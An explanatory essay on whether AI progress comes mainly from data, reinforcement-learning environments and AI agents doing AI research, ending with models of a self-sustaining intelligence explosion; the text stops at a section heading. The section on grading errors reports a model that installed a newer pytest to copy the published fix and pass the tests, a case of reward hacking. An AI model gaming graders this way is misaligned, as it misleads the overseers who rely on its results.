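*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that better data accounts for a large part of what most estimates count as algorithmic progress. Millidge wants forecasters to divide progress into compute, algorithms and data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 even though, he says, their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all designed to teach the skills that benchmarks measure.

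Qwen3's training set was larger as well as better targeted, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the text's quality from the effect of its quantity. Millidge acknowledges that his argument comes from experience and offers no detailed evidence. He proposes testing it by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on text from each year, using the same amount of compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the threefold-a-year estimate, seems to support a different explanation. Ho and colleagues allowed for better methods to make a model perform as if it were larger or had been trained on more text. They attributed 16.8% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to getting more from text and 2.1% to getting more from parameters. Larger models and training sets accounted for the remaining 81%.

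Cunningham and colleagues cite this study as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck, since better algorithms seem to let language models learn more from the same data. But language models can also learn more from each token because the text is better, and Ho and colleagues say that their statistical model cannot separate the two causes. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the result consistent with Millidge's view but weak evidence for it. The uncertainty is very large, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameters instead.

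The 2024 study also measured how well models predict Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. Practice questions that improve exam scores might not improve these predictions at all. Byrnes similarly suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data improves benchmark results and applications but probably not loss. Millidge and the 2024 study may therefore be describing largely different gains.

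In image recognition, by contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that new algorithms mostly saved compute and did little to reduce the amount of data needed. Their benchmark, ImageNet, comes with its own training images, which gave researchers less reason to look for better ones.

Algorithms that need less compute will lower the cost of future improvements, but by less than algorithms that also need less data. Suppose teaching a model a new skill takes $50 million of compute and $50 million of tasks written by experts. If new algorithms need a tenth of the compute but just as many tasks, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million, and further savings in compute can never bring it below $50 million. If they also need only a tenth of the tasks, the total falls to $10 million. If most past progress came from people building better data, then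 much of what forecasters call design is data production, which better algorithms will not necessarily make cheaper.

### Swapping the text and the recipe

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a 2026 test much like the one Millidge had proposed. Researchers combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. A recipe includes the network design, the optimiser and the other training settings. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest came from OLMo-2, an open model. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

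The researchers trained each combination with up to 10^19 operations, about one 60,000th of Chinchilla's compute. For each amount of compute, they looked for the best balance between model size and the amount of text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because losses measured on different text would not be comparable. At the largest size, newer text improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

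The gains from updating the text and updating the recipe overlap. If they multiplied, updating both would make training about 44 times as efficient over six years. The measured gain was 1.57-fold a year, which makes training about 15 times as efficient over the same period. The researchers describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because a formula that adds a fixed amount for each text and each recipe explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the combined gain is only about a third of what independence would imply.

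The experiment is good evidence that text selection mattered more than recipes for small models on these tests, but much weaker evidence about frontier models. Large models have more capacity to spare for bad text than small ones. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. For example, if a developer keeps the best tenth of a 100-trillion-token collection, a 50-trillion-token training run has to go through it five times, and a run ten times as long has to do so 50 times. The researchers note that dozens of passes work worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

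The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, possibly because the tests hardly covered those subjects. The experiment also captured little of the benefit of changes that keep large training runs stable or make long documents practical to process. The researchers suspect that these changes were the main contribution of work on models.

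Most of the text collections were different selections from the same web archive, so better selection can produce only a limited gain unless developers find or create new material. The experiment didn't include AI-generated text or work by paid experts, which Millidge considers central to recent progress.

### Practice tasks and their graders

Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of data, which developers call environments. An environment combines a task, a place for the model to work on it and a way to grade the result. It might contain a program with a bug, a folder of company documents or a working copy of a shopping website. *AutoGym* (2026), which presents a system for generating environments, claims that environments increasingly limit progress more than the learning algorithm does. Its developers have an interest in that conclusion, but other developers are also putting a lot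 of work into environments.

*MiMo-V2.6* gives an unusually detailed account of them:

| Kind of task | Where the tasks come from | How the result is graded |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Changes on GitHub, requests from Xiaomi's staff, existing code, public collections, data vendors | Automated tests |
| Computer security | Tens of thousands of bugs already confirmed by people | Whether the program crashes in the specified way and place |
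| Office work | Scenarios built by AI agents from real files and imitation software | Code for definite facts, a language model for the rest |
| Visual design | Websites, games, slides and other artefacts | Written criteria and comparisons between attempts |

In each step of reinforcement learning, Xiaomi's models made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts. The compute for this training cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's cost. The larger model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this training.

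Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much they spend on making environments. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of developers' spending on data of any kind. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had about $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and believed that most of it came from large AI developers. He thought it plausible that developers' spending on data was growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as their spending on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data, but OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 is far larger.

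In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that if data became the bottleneck, they would expect developers to spend more on data than on compute. Publicly available spending figures suggest this has not happened, which is some evidence against data being the main constraint today. Particular kinds of data could still be scarce, because a developer may be unable to buy enough good tasks quickly at any price.

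Tasks that are easy to check automatically are the easiest to supply. For a programming task, a developer can take an existing change on GitHub, undo it and ask the model to make it again. Xiaomi requires a bug-fixing task to have tests that fail before the original fix and pass after it, with the same results in eight repeated runs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for AI agents, reports that one project built more than 45,000 programming environments from about 10,000 code repositories. Another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), finds that much of the work on turning existing tasks into environments focuses on programming.

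Such tasks are harder to build for ordinary computer use, in which a model operates programs through the screen as a person would. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a conflict between grading reliably and covering a wide range of software. A developer can inspect the database behind its own copy of a website and see exactly what a model changed, but usually can't do this with somebody else's product. The automated system described in *SCALECUA* (2026) produced more than 24,000 computer-use tasks with automatic checks but only about 3,000 high-quality tasks for reinforcement learning. For work such as choosing a research direction, a grader might have to wait months for the result, and even then people might disagree about whether the choice was right.

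### Data made by AI

AI systems already produce much of this data. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), language models write tasks for artificial websites and the programs that check the answers, without human labeling. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to build programming environments from GitHub. Xiaomi uses AI agents to write tasks, attempt them and look for mistakes in the grading.

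Automatic checks let a model learn from tasks it usually fails. A model that solves a task one time in ten has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and training can then reinforce whatever worked. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance falls to 1.6%, and most of the compute produces nothing to learn from. Millidge says reinforcement learning began to work partly because earlier training had made models good enough to succeed occasionally. Unlike distillation, this method does not need a stronger model to supply the answers, so it can improve frontier models.

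Adding more tasks continues to help, but with diminishing returns. *CUA-Gym* cites two programming projects in which performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tasks and had not levelled off at tens of thousands. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 tasks adds five points, the next five points take 90,000 more tasks. AI systems could make this affordable by cutting the cost of each task, but performance would keep rising steadily only if tasks kept getting cheaper or developers kept spending more.

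Grading errors are another obstacle. When Xiaomi asked a model to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, the model installed a newer version of pytest and looked there for the published fix. A grader that runs only the tests would reward this as much as an honest repair. Xiaomi used an AI agent to find such shortcuts and removed them, repeating the search until the agent found no more. It still checks for new ones during training, because a model can get better at cheating as it becomes more capable. Alibaba likewise had to filter out checks that did not work. These problems suggest that AI can greatly reduce the human labour per task, but that developers must use some of the saved labour for verification.

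AI systems could also improve the selection of ordinary text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by experiment. They could train models on different selections and keep whichever works best. This would replace a shortage of good data with a need for more compute to run experiments. Small experiments might be misleading if strict filtering stops helping at larger scales.

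Human work still supplies much of the raw material. Xiaomi's programming tasks draw on repairs people made, and its security tasks on bugs people confirmed. AI systems can vary and extend this material, but for skills without such records, someone still has to decide what counts as good work. Millidge compares paying experts to cover one skill after another to earlier expert systems, whose builders tried to write specialists' knowledge directly into programs. He expects this approach to be slow and extremely expensive, so he came to expect advanced AI somewhat later. His argument is strongest for skills that need new expert judgements for every kind of task. It is much weaker for programming, where a test can grade thousands of attempts without another expert.

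## What AI systems add to research

If AI research is short of people who can design better systems, AI systems that do research should ease the shortage. AI agents can already keep experiments going for days by writing code, running it and reading the results on their own. How much they speed up research depends mainly on which work people still have to do.

### When AI does part of the work

Suppose a project is a series of steps that have to happen one after another, and AI does 80% of the work in no time. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the project goes five times faster. However good the AI gets at its own share, the speedup cannot rise above five. If AI does a share s of such work instantly:

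speedup = 1 / (1 − s)

If an AI instantly does half the work in a project, the project finishes twice as fast, and if it does 99%, the project finishes 100 times as fast. If the AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 28% of the original time, a speedup of only 3.6. Under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends on both the share of work the AI does and how much faster it does it, so the remaining human work sets a limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because its Claude models now produce so much code that human review has become the constraint.

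Benjamin Jones, the economist who studied the burden of knowledge, applies similar logic to whole research budgets in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a laboratory can move people from tasks that AI has taken over to the remaining ones, which makes the limits much higher. If AI does 80% of the tasks, five times as many people can work on each of the others. If those tasks then go five times faster, the total gain is 5 × 5, or 25-fold. Jones also assumes that machines start out with a third of the budget and that perfect machines would free this money too, which raises the limit to about 56-fold.

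| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Limit for one sequential project | Limit in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 56 |
| 90% | 10 | 225 |

The last column uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Jones takes this value from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where it was roughly the median. That study measured how the contributions of team members combine, so the value may not hold for machines.

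AI research probably falls between the two columns. Jones's limits leave out duplicated work and the wait for training runs. But Amdahl's law limits the speed of each project, not the number of projects, and a researcher who only has to set the direction can oversee several at once.

In Jones's model, how many kinds of work machines take over matters more than how well they do each one. To make progress ten times faster, machines that take over 80% of human tasks would have to become about ten times as productive. At 60%, they would need to be about a hundred times as productive, and below roughly half, no level of productivity is enough. Jones points out that his computer can invert the matrix for a large regression in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

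### Picking the low apples

Jones treats a task as something AI either can or cannot do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, similarly divide improvements into those an agent can find and those it cannot. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower branches. The robot may find apples that people have missed, but once the lower branches are bare, running it again achieves almost nothing.

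Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. A laboratory spends x on people and y on agents, and p and q are the rates at which each finds improvements per dollar. Then:

share still unfound = h × e^(−(px + qy)) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

The first term covers the improvements that both agents and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Suppose, for example, that agents can find 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do.

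| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 25% |
| $3 million | 26% | 38% |
| $5 million | 39% | 40% |
| $10 million | 63% | 40% |

The cheapest plan is to spend the first $1.8 million on agents and everything after that on people. The agents find a third of all the improvements, which people would have needed $4.1 million to find. This saves the laboratory $2.3 million, but the saving never grows. After spending $30 million, the laboratory has achieved what people alone would have achieved with about $32 million.

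In most other models of AI in research, the benefit is larger and lasts longer. In one type, AI multiplies each researcher's productivity. If it doubled productivity permanently, $30 million would buy as much progress as $60 million did before. In another type, AI systems replace researchers completely, so a laboratory can add researchers by adding compute. Cunningham and Shetty think neither type fits the present well, because agents already make improvements by themselves but cannot yet replace a researcher.

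In their model, progress can stall, but it jumps again when a new generation of agents finds improvements that were beyond the previous generation's reach. These jumps may look like a smooth trend, because developers release AI models often and because each human discovery can give agents new things to improve. The jumps could even sustain themselves if each generation found enough improvements to extend the next generation's reach by more than its own reach had grown.

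The model leaves out AI that assists people, as well as shortages of compute for experiments. Its most important quantity, the agent's reach, is also hard to estimate. Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and they describe the second figure as a very loose reading of the evidence.

The examples suggest that agents stick to easy improvements. Karpathy let an agent work on his small nanochat model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%. He had not found these changes himself, but he said they were not groundbreaking research. On a benchmark of numerical programs, one of the largest speedups, 142-fold, came from replacing plain Python code with a standard library.

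### Two years of records on a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, the training competition behind Gundlach's low estimate of algorithmic progress, can be used to compare agents with people because every record is public. Using an AI coding assistant to go through the changes, METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

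METR rated how obvious each idea was. The Muon optimiser, which came out of the competition, counted as a breakthrough, while upgrading a software library counted as shallow. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a speedup of about 21-fold, and all deeper ideas for only about 1.5-fold. Agents that can find only shallow improvements could therefore contribute a great deal to a task like this one.

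However, many of the easy gains relied on hard work done elsewhere. Techniques imported directly from other research brought a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas 3-fold, and ideas invented for the competition 1.6-fold. One contributor got a 30% speedup by adopting a newly released library with a sophisticated design. Imports dominated the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones used new ideas, as expected once contributors had caught up with published research.

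Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents noticed that the compiled program was ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but it considers this weak evidence that agents' work is shallower than people's, because a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. Nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

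### What $10,000 of agent work buys

A controlled test avoids most of these gaps. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) compares what an agent and people can achieve with the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget below which a laboratory would achieve more by spending the money on the agent.

METR first had to estimate the cost of human labor. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or around 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model estimated the hours behind every record from the record's code and notes, and METR raised those estimates because the model had guessed too low for the six records METR could check. METR settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

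The effort needed for each percentage gain hardly changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the law of motion, constant effort implies a β of about 0, which means that improvements had not become harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the AI model's estimates matched the contributors' memories only loosely. The contributors said that the remaining ideas were thinning out while their own tools and intuition got better. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That fits a competition in which a full training run takes less than two minutes, but it may not be true of a laboratory whose experiments run for weeks.

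METR then had six models work on the code from March 2026, each with up to $10,000, five days and 32 graphics processors. It timed each solution many times, since random variation can make a useless change look fast. The apparent gains of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%.

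At METR's rate, people would have produced Opus 4.8's improvement for about $3,750, well under half the cost of a full run. Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of them. Less waste would make the improvements cheaper but probably not much larger. METR counted only labour for the people, but including computing would make little difference, because the two contributors had each spent just $3,000 to $4,000 on it, spread over 25 records between them.

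The competition's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of data loading, which the model had found by examining its own timing logs. He called most of the rest "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. Some of the rejected changes, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was almost low enough, worked only because they were fitted to the competition's exact target loss.

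The horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost. If people could achieve 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The size of the speedup doesn't depend on that estimate, and it is small compared with the work of the contributors, who had put in roughly 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000.

These results partly support the apple-picking model. Agents made quick gains and then fell behind, but the newer agents' gains kept rising roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget still brought a little more. The starting code already contained some work by earlier agents. Under the model, that should leave fewer gains for later agents.

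Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that Opus 5 has since scored far above Opus 4.8 on a test of exploring unfamiliar environments. It also notes that the METR study leaves out people and AI working together, which is how most researchers use these systems.

Agents appear to do far better on code that nobody has already optimized. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Mythos Preview is a different model from those METR tested, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a 52-fold gain on one task and a 1.5% gain on another is what one would expect if agents mostly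 make improvements that experts already know how to make.

### Research without a score

In all these tests, the agent knows what number it is trying to improve. But much of research is deciding what to measure, or noticing that a line of work has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' researchers, who had spent months on the questions, graded the results.

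One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. It could ask other AI systems to review its drafts.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction on this point, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, though they found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

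When those hypotheses ran into difficulties, the agent working on personas committed to one method after five hours, although it had planned 42 hours of exploration. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, with about 110 hours left, and set out to argue that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, compared its reasoning to "proof by example". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

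The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised, and the reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues had only bad papers to show the reviewers, so they cannot tell whether the reviewers recognise good research or simply reject everything. The reviewers' verdicts may therefore be a poor basis for training future agents.

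Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen a different approach to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, produced most of the same failures, although this agent did find realistic data and used its whole budget in just over two days. The specific errors in the agents' logs, such as giving up on an idea after one weak test, are more convincing than the grades, and they point to a lack of research taste.

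Agents have done much better on an open problem with a clear score. Anthropic asked whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and scored each method by how much of the gap between poor and perfect supervision it closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. Anthropic ran the test itself, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

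Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude for moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour, and found 129. It then showed various models only the record up to the detour and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

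Every comparison behind the 64% came from a moment when the researcher had chosen badly, so the figure does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Even in these cases, Mythos Preview failed to do better about a third of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like and uses it mainly to follow progress between models. That progress is also uncertain, because with 129 cases chance alone can move each percentage by about eight points in either direction.

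The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic tested single steps in sessions that a person was steering. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two agents also handled many small corrections well, but neither ever decided to abandon its approach and start again.

Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, because ideas as important as the Transformer are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to just two changes, which fits poorly with this view. But an agent today could run the experiments behind one of those changes, the Chinchilla correction, if somebody first suspected that the industry's rule was wrong.

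### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up real AI research comes from the companies that sell it or from their staff.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Code per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Claude's success on its most open-ended programming tasks, May 2026 | 76% | Anthropic, with a Claude model as judge |
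| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times (median) | 130 Anthropic research staff, estimating their own |
| Productivity gain from AI, early 2026 | 1.4–2 times (median) | 349 technical workers, estimating their own for METR |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the rise still implies a more than twofold productivity gain for individual researchers. Anthropic also suspects that the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold median in its poll. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to remove at least three quarters of the time a single project takes to speed it up fourfold, which is a lot to expect from faster coding alone.

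The METR survey's lower range comes from a wider group of workers, so the two surveys may disagree partly because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and more practice with it. Both surveys rely on people's guesses about how they would have done without AI. METR urges great caution with such estimates and cites a 2025 study in which people did worse with AI help than without it. That study tested much weaker systems than those of 2026, but it is still a reason not to treat either survey's results as measurements.

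Individual successes have also turned out to be smaller than first claimed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that staff credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks of use. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In a separate survey, only four of 18 staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher after three months' work on the software around it. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document about the model does not mention this.

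If AI were greatly speeding up research, models should be improving faster. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's own version of the ECI, estimates that scores rose by about eight points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A rise of that size used to take around six months. Anthropic's steepest estimate puts growth after Opus 4.6 at more than four times its earlier rate. But a trend that depends on one new model can easily flatten again. If the pace on the public index had doubled from April 2026, the best model would have been about six points above the old trend by September. GPT-6 Astra was within about a point of the old trend.

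The public index is therefore evidence against a lasting doubling of progress, but it cannot rule out the productivity gains that researchers report. Suppose AI quadrupled the output of every researcher at the leading laboratories while their compute for experiments stayed on its usual path. With a third of the weight on labour and σ at 1, research effort would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Algorithms account for roughly half of the growth in capability, so the index would rise only about 30% faster at first, which would add about two points over five months. Doubling researchers' output instead would add less than one point, which is smaller than the differences between editions of the index.

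## Whether automated research could outrun diminishing returns

AI agents already help with AI research. This creates a feedback loop in which the algorithms they find make the next generation of agents more capable, and those agents find better algorithms. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because improvements also get harder to find. The loop has to add research effort faster than rising difficulty uses it up. If it does, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or chips.

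### When AI does all the research

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a simple hypothetical laboratory whose chips never change. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling in efficiency takes more papers than the last, but there are also more researchers to write them.

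| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if difficulty rises steeply | Months | Papers needed if it rises gently | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling requires twice as many papers as the one before, every doubling takes two months. If it requires three times as many, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. If it requires only 50% more, each takes 25% less time, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months, though physical limits would end the process long before that. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, since each doubling requires more papers than the last.

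The law of motion gives the same threshold. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, research effort R rises in proportion to efficiency A, because twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in about ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the whole series of doublings would take less than three months.

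Eth and Davidson estimate r at about 1 to 4 from past data and lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, a range that spans the threshold. In a later Forethought report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from 1.4, an estimate for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because efficient training makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, and raise it to 4 to account for post-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits.

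Almost every step in this chain changes r by more than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and most of the steps are judgements. The cut for experiments is particularly mild, at a quarter of r. Ho and Whitfill's correction would remove two thirds at that point, leaving 0.75 even before the final adjustment. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by giving r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which makes an acceleration about 60% likely.

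They simulate what would follow if a developer could replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that r would then fall steadily towards zero as software approached its limits. With r starting at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits. They estimate a chance of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would.

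The initial jump accounts for much of this. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. If automation cut that to 11 days and r were only 0.7, each doubling would take about 9% longer than the one before, using their median values for the effects of duplicated work and fixed compute for experiments. Software would still double about 15 times in the first year, compared with four at the earlier pace. This estimate ignores any further slowdown as software nears its limits. A burst of progress after full automation is therefore easier to defend than an acceleration that sustains itself.

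Both results assume full automation. Forecasts that don't are more cautious. In an August 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven forecasting record, gave 8%.

### Fifteen per cent per point

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues start from partial automation. They ask how much more research gets done when a model is slightly better than its predecessor. In their model, progress accelerates by itself only if:

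returns to research × research effort gained per ECI point × response of the ECI to efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 because they assume algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the ECI's response to efficiency, based on a comparison of models' scores with their training compute, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points and a tenfold gain adds about 15. Nobody knows the middle term, which is how much each ECI point adds to research effort, but they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

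One rough estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its programming agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At 15% per point, productivity would have grown more than ninefold.

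Multiplying the three terms gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. That is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but the loop still adds to progress from other sources. If a developer hires enough people to raise efficiency by 1%, the better models then supply enough research effort for another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%.

The 9% could be too high or too low. The staff surveyed were estimating the effect of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. That gain also covers only people's output, while research effort includes compute for experiments. If labour has a third of the weight, research effort would rise by only about 3% per point.

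On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the gain per point. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have raised it by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did.

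The threshold depends on how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues use the older threefold estimate, but they also list Ho's guess of tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort still tripled, the returns to research would be 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1, and the threshold would drop to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%. The same 9% would then exceed the threshold, the loop would have a strength of 1.18, and a self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun.

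This reversal also assumes that larger training runs contributed nothing to the ECI's recent rise of 15 points a year. With a response of 6.5, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency accounts for the whole rise. If training compute had also grown 4.5-fold a year, effective compute would have grown 45-fold and the ECI would have risen by about 25 points. To match the actual 15, the response would have to be about 3.9. That would put the threshold at about 12%, and 9% would again fall short.

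The threshold therefore depends on how much of the ECI's rise comes from better algorithms. It is about 7% if all of the rise does, and about 15% if about half does. Ho's observation that training compute barely grew in the year before his essay favours the lower figure, but outsiders know too little about post-training compute to be sure.

Research effort may also have started to grow faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster and efficiency is not, the returns to research are below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

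### More tasks and cheaper work

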